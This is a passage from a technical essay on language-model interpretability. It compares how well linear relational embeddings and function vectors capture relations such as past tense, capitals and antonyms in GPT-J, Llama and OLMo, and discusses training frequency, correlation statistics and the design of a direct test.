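| Antonym | – | – | 73% (83%) |
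| Copy a letter | – | – | 98% (100%) |

The letter-case task gives the clearest result. With examples, the model makes no errors, but with a task vector it is right only about half the time, and its errors are typically the correct letter in the wrong case. The contrast is less clear for past tense and French, because the model does poorly on the mixed task even with examples.

Dong and colleagues expected copying and antonyms to be exceptions, since copying means $y = x$ and they treat an antonym as $y = -x$. The second assumption is doubtful because "big" and "small" are both adjectives about size, so their vectors should not be exact negatives. In the earlier example, their vectors are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which no rank-one matrix can swap.

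A real transformer adds to a hidden state at each layer, however, and does not compute the answer from scratch. This changes what a rank-one matrix can do, because the matrix that swaps antonyms is the identity plus a rank-one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A rank-one change to the query's state could reverse one feature and leave the rest unchanged. That would explain why task vectors succeed on antonyms and why function vectors partly succeed. But a vector does not swap uppercase and lowercase, though it should be able to if they also differ by one feature.

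A simpler explanation may be that "give the opposite" is a single instruction that works for both "big" and "small". Swapping case takes two instructions, and the query determines which one applies. A vector from mixed prompts may contain some of each instruction without the condition that chooses between them. If so, the difficulty comes from the task's dependence on the type of query, not from the relation being cyclic.

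Using more vectors helps only a little. Dong and colleagues replaced the state at every arrow in a four-example prompt with a task vector, instead of just the state at the last arrow. On the bijection tasks in Llama 13B, accuracy was 67.2% with no task vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow and 72.5% with one at every arrow.

These mixed tasks could be clear cases where only the LRE works, but Dong and colleagues did not fit LREs to them. An affine map could in principle swap the case of letters, as the antonym example shows, but it is unknown whether Llama's own computation is close to such a map.

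### Relations that depend on the matrix

Changes of word form, such as plurals, may be another case. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, the LRE's matrix without the anchor reached 90% on these relations in GPT-J, nearly as high as the full LRE. The anchor is the part of an LRE that most resembles a function vector, so if it contributes almost nothing to plurals, a function vector may also have less to contribute.

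The study also tested plurals with Llama 7B in eight languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words by adding many endings. It reports a similar pattern, but the matrix alone matched the full LRE less closely than in English. Averaged over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full LRE 68%.

The 90% figure also overstates some of the English results. At one fixed layer, the matrix gave the correct plural for all 42 nouns counted, but for nouns ending in "-ness", it gave the full word only 7 times and the bare stem 35 times. The faithfulness test checks only the first token, so it can count a stem as correct when the full word begins with the same token. A matrix that mostly copies the input word would therefore score well on such relations.

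Prefixes are different because words formed with "un-" nearly all begin with the same token. The dataset has only seven distinct first tokens for that relation, so the constant can supply most of the answer, and the matrix alone does worse.

These results suggest that a single added vector may work less well for relations whose LRE depends mainly on the matrix. The low zero-shot score for past tense in GPT-J fits this conjecture. A theoretical objection is that a function vector is added early enough to change how later layers process the subject, so it could affect the matrix as well as the constant.

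Evidence from other models also goes against the conjecture. Dong and colleagues found that task vectors produced the past tense for 91% of verbs in Llama 7B, although the prompt did not name the task. In Llama 13B, task vectors did better on word forms (85.2%) than on factual knowledge (68.8%), the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Task vectors replace a hidden state instead of adding to it, so these results do not refute a conjecture about added vectors. Nadaf's vectors are added, and they do very well on past tense and plurals, but his prompts name the task. If the conjecture is true, it probably applies only to vectors added to a bare query. A direct test would measure how much faithfulness drops without the anchor for each relation in one model, then check whether relations with smaller drops have lower zero-shot FV accuracy.

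## The case that both scores reflect other properties of a relation

On the common-cause view, the two methods could detect different things inside the model even if the relations with the most faithful LREs turned out to have the most accurate function vectors. The correlation could come from a property of the facts, such as how often they appear in the training text, or from the first-token scoring that both lines of research use.

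How much agreement a common cause can produce depends on how strongly it is related to each score. If two scores $X$ and $Y$ are linked only through a third variable $Z$, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}$$

A property that correlates at 0.8 with each score would therefore make the scores correlate at 0.64. To see whether any agreement is left after allowing for $Z$, researchers calculate a partial correlation:

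$$\rho_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}$$

This is zero when $Z$ explains all of the agreement.

### Training frequency

If "Paris" often appears near "France" in a model's training data, the model probably associates the two strongly. This should help both linear relation decoding and function vectors, because if "Paris" scores far higher than every other token, an imprecise affine map or function vector can still produce it.

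*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests this idea for LREs, using 24 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. The models were GPT-J and two older versions of OLMo (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), all trained on public text. For OLMo, the researchers counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. They also fitted LREs at eight points during training, the earliest after 41 billion tokens. For GPT-J, they used counts of co-occurrence within whole documents and fitted LREs only to the finished model.

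They mostly scored LREs by causality, the success rate of edits made with the inverted map. A relation's average co-occurrence count had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with its causality, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 among relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high causality even early in training. Some relations below it also had high causality.

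Rohweder and colleagues cite this work as showing that frequent co-occurrence makes LREs more faithful, although its main result concerns causality. For 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, they counted the training documents that mention each subject, each object, or both. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.57 with object frequency, 0.46 with joint frequency, and 0.14 with subject frequency.

The two studies therefore disagree about which frequency matters most. They use different scores, relations and ways of counting, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Object frequency may also partly measure how many answers a relation has, since the names of continents, languages and sports are common words that come from small sets.

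If object frequency were the only link between faithfulness and FV accuracy, the first formula above would limit their correlation to 0.57, even if frequency predicted FV accuracy perfectly. More realistically, if frequency correlated at 0.57 with both faithfulness and FV accuracy, their correlation with each other would be only 0.32. The frequency counts match names literally and miss alternative names, so the true relationship with frequency may be somewhat stronger.

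LRE scores can also be used to estimate how often a term appears in training text. The OLMo and GPT-J study trained a regression model on OLMo to do this, then applied it to GPT-J. Using LRE scores, the regression predicted object frequency to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, against 42% using the language model's accuracy and answer probabilities. It did less well on subject–object pairs. When trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it was right for 68% of pairs, but always guessing the average frequency was right for 67%. LRE scores therefore predict how common an answer is better than they predict how common a fact is.

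These results do not show that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on altered text. Models also know frequent facts well, and causality correlated at 0.74 with accuracy after five examples. The relation between a star and its constellation helps to separate frequency from knowledge. Its pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, so it knew most of these rare facts, but its LRE for them was unreliable, with a causality of only 44%.

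Product to company is the only other relation where accuracy was far above causality, and it is also rare in the training text. If rarity lowered both scores, its function vector should also do badly. But when the query was a list, the vector recovered most of GPT-J's performance with examples. Although this is only one relation, it is evidence against frequency being the complete explanation.

The main studies of function vectors do not appear to include similar counts, but an indirect comparison is possible for capitals. Todd and colleagues used a long list of countries, which must include many that are rare in text, and the function vector still did well on it. The LRE in OLMo-3-7B did poorly on the less common countries that Rohweder and colleagues added. Function vectors may be less sensitive to rarity than LREs, although the models differ and the added countries were unusually hard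 because their capitals are not their largest cities.

Co-occurrence counts are also less suitable outside factual relations. The correlation between these counts and causality was only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations. One of these relations links "researching history" to "historian", but text can explain what a historian does without using that exact phrase. The same problem could arise with word forms, since a model can learn the past tense without seeing "close" and "closed" together.

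### Subjects per answer

An LRE does not need to be very accurate if there are only a few possible answers. Suppose its errors add independent random noise to the score of each candidate, and that without noise the right answer leads the others by two standard deviations. The probability that it still comes first among $m$ candidates is

$$P(m) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z)\,\Phi(z+2)^{m-1}\,dz$$

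where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 92% for 2 candidates, 53% for 24 and 18% for 400. An equally good approximation can therefore look faithful for one relation and unfaithful for another.

The published scores for GPT-J fit this pattern. Across the 46 relations that Hernandez and colleagues scored, those with more distinct objects tended to have lower faithfulness, with a rank correlation of about −0.51 (calculated from the rounded figures).

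Rohweder and colleagues used a different measure, the mean number of subjects per answer, which correlated with faithfulness at only 0.355. The effect was clearer once they allowed for the entity lens, their readout of what a model associates with a subject. They fitted a straight line that predicts faithfulness from the lens score and took each relation's residual, meaning its actual faithfulness minus the predicted value. The residuals correlated with subjects per answer at 0.60. These are the three largest residuals in each direction:

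| Relation | Distinct objects | Subjects per answer | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name to gender | 2 | 9.5 | 0.53 | +0.29 |
| Person to university | 69 | 1.3 | 0.59 | +0.26 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 189.4 | 0.92 | +0.24 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| Person to father | 968 | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.38 |

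Their explanation is that an LRE can be faithful by elimination when there are few possible answers. The model need not recall gender when it reads a name if the map only has to separate two options. When there are hundreds of answers and nearly every subject has its own, faithfulness is close to zero whatever the subject's hidden state contains.

"Faithful" is generous for name to gender, though. A score of 0.53 is about 10 names out of 19, no better than tossing a coin. Nor do few answers guarantee a high score. In GPT-J, the LRE for landmark to continent scored 0.56, although always answering "Antarctica" would have been right for at least about 69% of the test facts. (That estimate assumes that every landmark GPT-J got wrong was in Antarctica, so the real share is probably higher.)

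Subjects per answer is also an incomplete measure. Capitals and fathers both have about one subject per answer, but the dataset contains 24 capitals and 968 fathers, so a comparison should include the number of possible answers too.

Results from a few tasks give little reason to expect a small set of answers to raise both scores. A small set might help function vectors too, since a vector that raises the scores of "positive" and "negative" leaves the model with only two likely options. But in GPT-J, the function vectors for movie-review sentiment, which has two answers, and athlete to sport, which has five, have little effect. The vector for capitals, which has nearly 200 answers, does much better. No one appears to have tested the effect systematically.

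### Likely answers and shared first tokens

Some answers are likely in almost any context, so an LRE or a function vector might need to raise their probability only slightly to make them the top prediction. Rohweder and colleagues measured this general likelihood by averaging the log probability that OLMo gives each answer's first token after ten short, generic openings. The average correlated with faithfulness at only −0.11. This is consistent with the 0.57 correlation for object frequency, because a rare full name can begin with a very common token, such as "John". No one seems to have measured how an answer's general likelihood affects function vectors.

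First-token scoring causes a more serious problem when many answers begin the same way. The names of 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with "University". In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct objects share a first token with another object, and the share reaches 58% for fathers and 61% for mothers.

For universities, this could account for the whole score. OLMo's own answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so an LRE that gave "University" every time would have a faithfulness of 0.59, the same as the score in the table. This match does not prove that the LRE behaves this way, but it means the score is not evidence that the LRE distinguishes one person's university from another's. A function vector that only made "University" more likely would raise its score in the same way.

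Shared first names should make the test easier for fathers and mothers, yet faithfulness is still only 0.07 in OLMo, so first-token scoring does not explain their low scores. First-token scoring can also make a score too low. In the tests on countries, OLMo wrote "Sao Paulo" instead of "São Paulo", which counted as a different first token.

A few badly scored relations can greatly change a correlation across relations. In two relations whose answers are years, the matching first token was only a space. When Rohweder and colleagues corrected these two, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness rose from 0.416 to 0.7355, although the other 26 relations had not changed.

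Shared first tokens are less of a concern for the existing comparison in GPT-J. Seven relations in Hernandez and colleagues' data overlap with the function vector tasks, and no two objects within any of these relations share a first token. Todd and colleagues used a longer list of capitals, which includes several that begin with "Port", but these are too few to explain the function vector's high score.

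### Ambiguous names

A model may also associate a subject's name with someone or something else. Rohweder and colleagues found that for the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it returned "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. The last few tokens of a name seem to determine which meaning the model represents.

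Misidentifying the subject could lower both scores, particularly for relations about people. An LRE would start from a hidden state that describes the wrong person. A function vector might be affected even more in the zero-shot test, because the query is a bare name, with no examples to suggest that the person is an actor. Leaving out facts that the model gets wrong should remove the worst cases, but it may keep some people whom the model identifies correctly only when given the full prompt.

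The evidence about confusing names consists mainly of individual examples from the lens, and the effect of such names on faithfulness and FV accuracy is unknown. That effect is also hard to separate from that of rarity. For example, the LRE for constellations could be poor because the facts are rare or because the stars have confusing names.

### What remains after controls, and which controls are missing

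The best reply to the common-cause view, at least for LREs, is that the lens still predicts faithfulness after Rohweder and colleagues control for some of these properties. Subjects per answer correlates at 0.355 with faithfulness and 0.086 with the lens score, so the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.7355 - 0.355 \times 0.086}{\sqrt{(1-0.355^2)(1-0.086^2)}} \approx 0.757$$

This is slightly higher than the original 0.7355. Controlling for how likely the answer's first token is in general gives 0.755, and controlling for both properties gives 0.784. So neither property can explain why the lens predicts faithfulness.

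However, these controls do not include how often the objects occur in the training text, the frequency measure most closely related to faithfulness in the same study. The lens might predict faithfulness partly because its score and faithfulness are both higher for common objects. The result also provides no evidence about FV accuracy.

To compare LREs with function vectors properly, researchers would need to test both on the same subjects in the same model, and to take these further steps:

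- Count how often subjects, objects and pairs of the two occur in the training text. GPT-J and the OLMo models are suitable because their training text is public.
- Record the number of possible answers, the number of subjects per answer and the general likelihood of each answer.
- Measure the model's accuracy on each relation, both with examples and from a bare query.
- Score complete answers instead of first tokens.
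- Ask the model to describe each subject, and set aside those it confuses with something else.
- Compare each score with the result of always giving the most common answer.

For the last step, if a method scores $S$ and the constant answer scores $M$, the method achieves $(S-M)/(1-M)$ of the possible improvement over the constant answer. This share is about 0 for universities in OLMo. For landmark to continent, a faithfulness of 0.92 becomes about 0.69, assuming OLMo answers "Antarctica" as often as it appears as the answer in the dataset.

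The number of relations limits how many of these properties a study can control for at once. With $n$ relations and $g$ controls, the standard error of a partial correlation after Fisher's $z$-transformation is about $1/\sqrt{n-g-3}$. If a study of 28 relations found a correlation of 0.6 after four controls, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.81. With the seven relations that currently overlap in GPT-J, four controls would make $n-g-3$ zero, leaving no way to estimate the uncertainty.

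## Whether the rankings agree where both have been measured

A limited search found no study that scores the same relations by both LRE faithfulness and FV accuracy. This is a little surprising, because Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau worked on both 2023 papers, and both groups released their code and data. The published scores for GPT-J allow a rough comparison across eight relations, though one is a loose match and only three have exact zero-shot FV accuracies.

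### The scores side by side

The ± figures are standard deviations across 24 sets of example subjects for faithfulness and five random seeds for FV accuracy. Where Todd and colleagues plot a task's accuracy without giving numbers, the table describes the curve. The last column uses half as a rough cutoff for each score.

| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Zero-shot FV accuracy | Pairs in each dataset (LRE; FV) | Outcome |
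|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 19.7% ± 5.9 | 76; separate list | LRE alone |
| Country to capital | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 83.2% ± 2.7 | 24; 197 | Both succeed |
| Athlete to sport | 0.76 ± 0.06 | Little effect (plot) | 318; same source | LRE alone |
| Antonym | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 48.2% ± 2.0 | 100; 2,398 | Between "both" and "LRE alone" |
| Word to first letter | 0.58 ± 0.09 | Clear gain (plot) | 241; separate list | Probably both |
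| Country to currency | 0.58 ± 0.08 | Clear gain (plot) | 30; separate list | Both or LRE alone |
| Landmark to country | 0.36 ± 0.06 | Clear gain (plot) | 836; same source | FV alone or neither |
| Product to company | 0.31 ± 0.14 | Clear gain (plot) | 522; same source | FV alone or neither |
| Person to instrument | 0.59 ± 0.10 | No score | 513; same source | Unknown |
| Person to occupation | 0.49 ± 0.08 | No score | 821; same source | Unknown |
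| Company to chief executive | 0.06 ± 0.03 | Not tested | 298; none | FV alone or neither |

The tasks match more closely in some rows than in others. For sport, landmarks and products, both groups drew on the same pairs. For antonyms, Hernandez and colleagues used only adjectives, while Todd and colleagues also included nouns and verbs. The first-letter tasks match only loosely. Todd and colleagues describe theirs as capitalizing a word's first letter, but *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, which reuses the task, gives the example "whose" to "W", so the answer seems to be a single capital letter.

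The prompts differ in every row because LRE prompts usually state the relation in words, while function vector prompts do not. Each group kept the items that GPT-J got right with that group's prompts, so the test subjects may differ even where the source is the same.

The small datasets also make some scores coarse. Each trial uses eight of the 24 countries in the LRE data as examples, which leaves 16 to test. A single country therefore changes the faithfulness for capitals by about 6 percentage points.

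### Cases that agree and cases that do not

The rankings clearly agree only on capitals, where both scores are above 0.8. Todd and colleagues drew their test countries from a list about eight times as long as the one in the LRE dataset.

Past tense looks like the opposite case when its function vector is tested on bare queries, but the result depends on the test. Its LRE is about as faithful as those for comparatives and superlatives, yet the vector seldom works on a bare query. In natural sentences, the vector's best score was 67%, about the same as the best for antonyms (68%), although its worst was much lower (16%, compared with 46% for antonyms).

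Plurals, another change of word form, show a milder version of the same mismatch. Their zero-shot FV accuracy is 47.0%, while the work on morphology described earlier found that LREs do well on them in GPT-J. There seem to be no published FV accuracies for comparatives or superlatives. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* trained vectors for both, on pairs such as "good" and "better", but used them only as components for solving analogies.

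The athlete-to-sport task is better evidence of a mismatch than past tense, because the two groups used the same athletes. The LRE picks the right sport for about three quarters of them, whereas the function vector has little effect. An unsuitable layer cannot explain this, since Todd and colleagues plot the vector's accuracy at every layer. The LRE also doesn't seem to need a prompt that mentions sport, since LREs generally did about as well on subject states from prompts containing only the subject. The state for LeBron James therefore probably contains "basketball" in a form that an affine map can read, but adding the function vector does not make GPT-J output it. The separate-steps view would predict this. However, the function vector may simply be a poor one, because the ten attention heads chosen for all tasks may not suit this task.

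Product to company and landmark to country may be mismatches in the other direction. Their LREs fail on most subjects, but their function vectors clearly raise accuracy. Without the accuracy figures, we can't tell whether the model succeeds on most subjects with the vectors or only on more than without them. The LREs' low faithfulness may also be peculiar to GPT-J, since both relations scored much higher in OLMo-3-7B.

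The company-to-CEO relation could be the most informative case, but no one appears to have tested a function vector for it. GPT-J names the right CEO for about 90 of the 298 companies when the prompt includes examples, which is enough for a test. If a single function vector made the model name the right CEO for most of those 90, the relation would be a far clearer example of "FV alone" than products or landmarks.

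Seven relations in GPT-J have a faithfulness below 0.31, including those for a person's father and mother, and none has a measured FV accuracy. The shared-structure view predicts that function vectors fail on exactly these relations. Leaving out one end of a scale also tends to weaken a correlation, so the eight relations with both measurements could understate the real agreement.

### What the rank correlations come to

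By faithfulness, the three relations with exact scores rank as past tense, capital, antonym. By FV accuracy, they rank as capital, antonym, past tense. The differences in rank are 2, 1 and 1, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(4+1+1)}{3(9-1)} = -0.5$$

This number means very little. Three relations can appear in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six.

Some relations appear only in plots, so the exact correlation is unknown, but it can be bounded. Excluding the loosely matched first-letter relation leaves seven, and sport is assumed to have the lowest FV accuracy of these. The order of capital, antonym and past tense is fixed, while currency, landmark and product could fall anywhere above sport, so the correlation lies between −0.82 and 0.50. If sport could also fall anywhere, the range would widen to between −0.89 and 0.82. A strong positive correlation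 among the seven would therefore require the sport vector to do better than the plot suggests.

The harder test described earlier, in which the model must transform the last item of a list, provides a larger set of exact numbers. It covers five of the relations, including the first-letter task, on which GPT-J scored 76% with the vector and 75% with examples. Todd and colleagues also made vectors for this test by combining others. For example, to get the capital of the last country, they took the vector for the capital of the first country, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. GPT-J scored 60% with this combined vector, four times its score with the ordinary one.

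The table compares several versions of the vector score with GPT-J's faithfulness. All the correlations are calculated from the published scores.

| Vector score | Relations | Rank correlation with GPT-J faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J function vectors, zero-shot | Past tense, capital, antonym | −0.5 |
| GPT-J function vectors, lists | Those three, first letter, product to company | −0.5 |
| The same, as a share of accuracy with examples | Same five | −0.6 |
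| GPT-J combined vectors, lists | Same five | −0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B function vectors, lists | Same five | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B function vectors, lists | Same five | 0.9 |
| GPT-J task vectors (Hendel and colleagues) | Past tense, capital, antonym, native language | −0.2 |

The correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.9 when the vectors come from Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-J, with the same relations and faithfulness scores in both rows. One possible reason is that function vectors work better in the larger model, so an agreement appears that was obscured by the weaker vectors in GPT-J. But the faithfulness scores come from GPT-J in both cases, and with five relations, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.9 about 8% of the time.

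The result for task vectors is just as fragile. Without native language, the other three relations rank in the same order as they do by faithfulness, so the correlation is 1. Including native language lowers it to −0.2.

The correlation also depends on the choice of LRE score. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* generally prefers causality to faithfulness. Ranking the three relations with exact zero-shot accuracies by causality gives the order capital, past tense, antonym, and changes the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5.

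A correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is at least 0.89 with six relations, 0.79 with seven, or 0.65 with ten. With five, the rankings must match perfectly or be perfectly reversed. The −0.5 correlation from the list test has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.96 to 0.68, which is compatible with all three views. The published scores therefore show that individual relations can differ between the two tests, but not how well the rankings agree overall.

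### Whether shuffled labels change the order

Past tense might do much better in the shuffled-label test. Todd and colleagues plot these results by task but give numbers only for the average over six tasks, which is 90.8% in GPT-J. Even if the other five tasks all scored 100%, the lowest score consistent with this average would be

$$6 \times 90.8 - 5 \times 100 = 44.8\%$$

Past tense must therefore score at least 44.8%, more than twice its zero-shot accuracy. If past tense came first, capitals second and antonyms last, the order would match the ranking by faithfulness and the correlation would be 1.

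Such a change would weakly support the shared-structure view, however, because shuffled examples already show what kind of answer to give. The shuffled-label test also appears to hide differences between vectors. Adding each attention head's output at its own layer improved performance on the past-tense task in the zero-shot test but made no difference with shuffled labels.

### A direct test

A direct test needs many more relations. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% level, a study would need about 20 relations if the correlation is 0.6, about 47 if it is 0.4 and about 85 if it is 0.3, plus roughly one more for each control variable. About 50 would be a reasonable target. The relations should include word forms, facts and commonsense. Researchers should choose them before seeing either score, because otherwise they could easily pick relations that already look linear.

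OLMo-3-7B would be a good model to start with, because its training text is public and Rohweder and colleagues have already fitted LREs for 28 relations in it. Those relations all concern named entities, so past tense and antonyms would need new LREs. A pilot should first confirm that function vectors work in OLMo, because they failed in Gemma 3. Repeating the study in a second model would show whether the result is specific to OLMo.

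Both methods should use the same subjects and prompts. For each relation, researchers could divide the subjects into three groups: one for extracting the LRE and the function vector, one for choosing the layer and scale, and one for testing. The prompts could contain example pairs without naming the relation, as in the original work on function vectors. Researchers should also try the same number of layers and scales for each method, because a wider search would give one an unfair advantage.

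Each relation needs enough test subjects to give a precise faithfulness score. Lu and colleagues' relations each had at least three, and they set no higher minimum. With three subjects, faithfulness can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 100 subjects, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 percentage points. Some relations, such as those about US presidents, will never have 100 subjects, so their scores should carry less weight.

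Repeating the whole procedure with different random groups would show how reliable each score is. Noise in either score weakens the observed correlation. If $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the correlations between repeated measurements of each score, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_X r_Y}$$

With reliabilities of $r_X = 0.9$ and $r_Y = 0.7$, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.63. Without repeated measurements, a low correlation could mean either that the methods measure different things or that one of them is noisy. A second measure of linearity would also help. In the four models Lu and colleagues tested, their measure of how well an affine map fits a relation correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

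The researchers should also fix their controls in advance, including training frequency and the number of possible answers.

Two further analyses would cost little. One would compare the methods subject by subject, to see whether the function vector succeeds more often on the countries whose capitals the LRE gets right than on the others. This comparison holds constant anything that all subjects of a relation share, such as the number of possible answers. The other would fit a second LRE while the function vector, instead of the examples, supplies the relation:

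$$F(\mathbf{s}, c_0 \text{ with } v_r \text{ added}) \approx W_r'\mathbf{s} + b_r'$$

If this map is faithful, the computation that the vector triggers is close to affine. None of the function vector experiments described so far tested this.

### Which results would favor each view

The shared-structure view predicts a clear positive correlation, perhaps 0.6 or higher, that remains after the controls. Few relations should fall in the "LRE alone" and "FV alone" cells, and the chief-executive and parent relations should fail both tests. Within a relation, the two methods should tend to succeed on the same subjects. The second LRE should be faithful wherever the first is.

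A correlation near zero would support the separate-steps view, but only if repeated measurements showed that both scores were reliable. The mismatches should also persist when the subject groups change. If sport and past tense stayed in the "LRE alone" category even with the best layer and scale for each, that would be strong evidence that conveying a relation and extracting its answer are separate difficulties. A second LRE that failed where the function vector succeeded would show that the vector can trigger a computation that is not affine.

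On the common-cause view, the correlation could be high before the controls but should fall close to zero after them. This result would be the hardest to interpret, because controlling for frequency could remove much of the correlation even if the shared-structure view were right. For example, frequent training on a fact might make the model store it in a compact form that helps both methods.

Saved versions of a model from different points in training could help separate these explanations. Researchers could check whether faithfulness and FV accuracy for a relation rise at the same time, and whether this holds among equally frequent relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* notes that early versions of a model tend to repeat the same token, which inflates faithfulness, so researchers would need to use causality alongside it.

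## Whether a low score shows missing structure or a weak measurement

The mismatch between the two scores for athlete to sport in GPT-J may be real, or it may disappear with a better way of extracting the function vector. The same doubt applies to most low scores for either method. Several 2026 studies use different or stronger methods, and their results suggest which scores would change.

### A small model in which both methods should work

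*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* offers a theory of how a transformer could store facts compactly. It considers $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation maps each subject to a different answer from one shared pool. A one-layer transformer can recall all these facts if each subject's embedding has $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions. The embedding encodes the subject's answer for each relation in a separate block, and an MLP selects the block for the relation in the prompt.

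A simple gate illustrates how an MLP can do this. Let $a_j$ be a number from block $j$, strictly between −1 and 1, and let $r_j$ be 1 for the relation in the prompt and 0 for every other relation. Then

$$a_{\text{out}} = \sum_{j=1}^{R}\text{ReLU}(a_j + 2r_j - 1) - 1$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The requested relation contributes $a_j + 1$. Every other relation has $a_j - 1$, which is negative, so it contributes nothing. Subtracting 1 at the end leaves the requested $a_j$.

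For a fixed relation, this output is an affine function of the subject's embedding, so its Jacobian is the same for every subject and an LRE would reproduce the output perfectly. The relation enters only as a constant added before the ReLU, so a single vector could supply it. Both methods would then succeed on every relation, as they should if the shared-structure view is right.

Training produced a similar arrangement in small transformers with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. The researchers then froze a trained network and wrote new facts into the subjects' embeddings. The network answered many questions about these facts correctly, so its MLP had learned to select answers rather than store them.

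The model often selected the wrong relation's answer when the embeddings were too small. With 16 relations and 48 numbers per embedding, accuracy fell to 59%. In 84% of the errors, the model gave the subject's answer for a different relation, compared with 0.37% for random errors. The right answer received 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's other answers received 34% between them. With embeddings this small, even correct answers probably led the alternatives only slightly. An approximation such as an LRE or a function vector could easily get them wrong, which would lower both scores for facts that the model gets right.

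### What a trained probe can show

The same study looked for this structure in five pretrained language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each of 42 relations, the researchers trained a probe, which is a simple function that predicts something from a model's hidden states. Each probe was an affine map from the subject's state to the decoder's vector for the first token of the right answer. The researchers tested each probe on subjects left out of its training data.

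On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time in the three models tested. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14 to 18%. According to the study, Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobian estimates and found no linear encoding of these decoder vectors. Their LREs instead predict the model's final hidden state, an easier target.

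These results do not imply that LRE scores are generally far too low. The probes' accuracy is close to the average faithfulness of LREs in GPT-J, and the probes did not cover the relations on which LREs do worst. The names of people's parents were in the instructions for compiling the dataset but are not in the final list of relations. The list does include a company's main founder, which is similar to its chief executive, but the average for companies combines this relation with easier ones such as country and industry.

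As with LREs, a probe's success does not prove that the model uses the information the probe decodes. At the final layer, the subject's state can no longer affect the answer, because no later layer remains to carry information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. The Jacobian of the answer with respect to that state is therefore exactly zero. Yet the probes did only slightly worse there than at their best layer, about three quarters of the way through the model.

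A probe could also succeed indirectly, for example by predicting a person's main language from their country of birth. Some prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which", so the subject's state may already have contained information about the question.

If a probe succeeds where an LRE fails, either the Jacobian estimate is poor or the model does not use the information linearly. Running Hernandez and colleagues' causal test with the probe's matrix could help decide between these explanations. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports that similar edits to the subject's state worked in its small transformers, but it includes no such test for the pretrained models.

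### Matching the model's own answers

Valer and colleagues train their probe on the model's answers instead of the right ones. Given a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", the model answers a question about its tense. The probe sees only the hidden state for the sentence, without the question, and tries to reproduce the model's probabilities for "past", "present" and "future". With $p_i(y)$ for the model's probability of answer $y$ on sentence $i$ and $q_i(y)$ for the probe's, training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

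$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{q_i(y)}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

The study covers four sentence properties: language, tense, truthfulness and subjectivity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's top answers agreed closely with the model's, with F1 scores from 0.88 to 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement). In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the F1 score was about 0.90 or higher for tense and truthfulness, but 0.62 for language and 0.50 for subjectivity. LREs came close to the probe only on truthfulness, so Valer and colleagues conclude that Jacobian estimates miss some linear structure.

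They are probably right, but the comparison favors the probe. The probe was trained on at least 6,000 sentences per property, while each LRE used five. The two methods also needed different prompts. The search for the LRE's scaling constant $\beta$ only went up to 5, which was the best value for three of the four properties in Llama. A larger $\beta$ might have done better, as it did in the study of morphology.

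Their results also contain a warning about high scores. Gemma gives nearly the same answer to every question about subjectivity, so a constant could imitate it. To detect such cases, Valer and colleagues compute

$$C = 1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p_i)}$$

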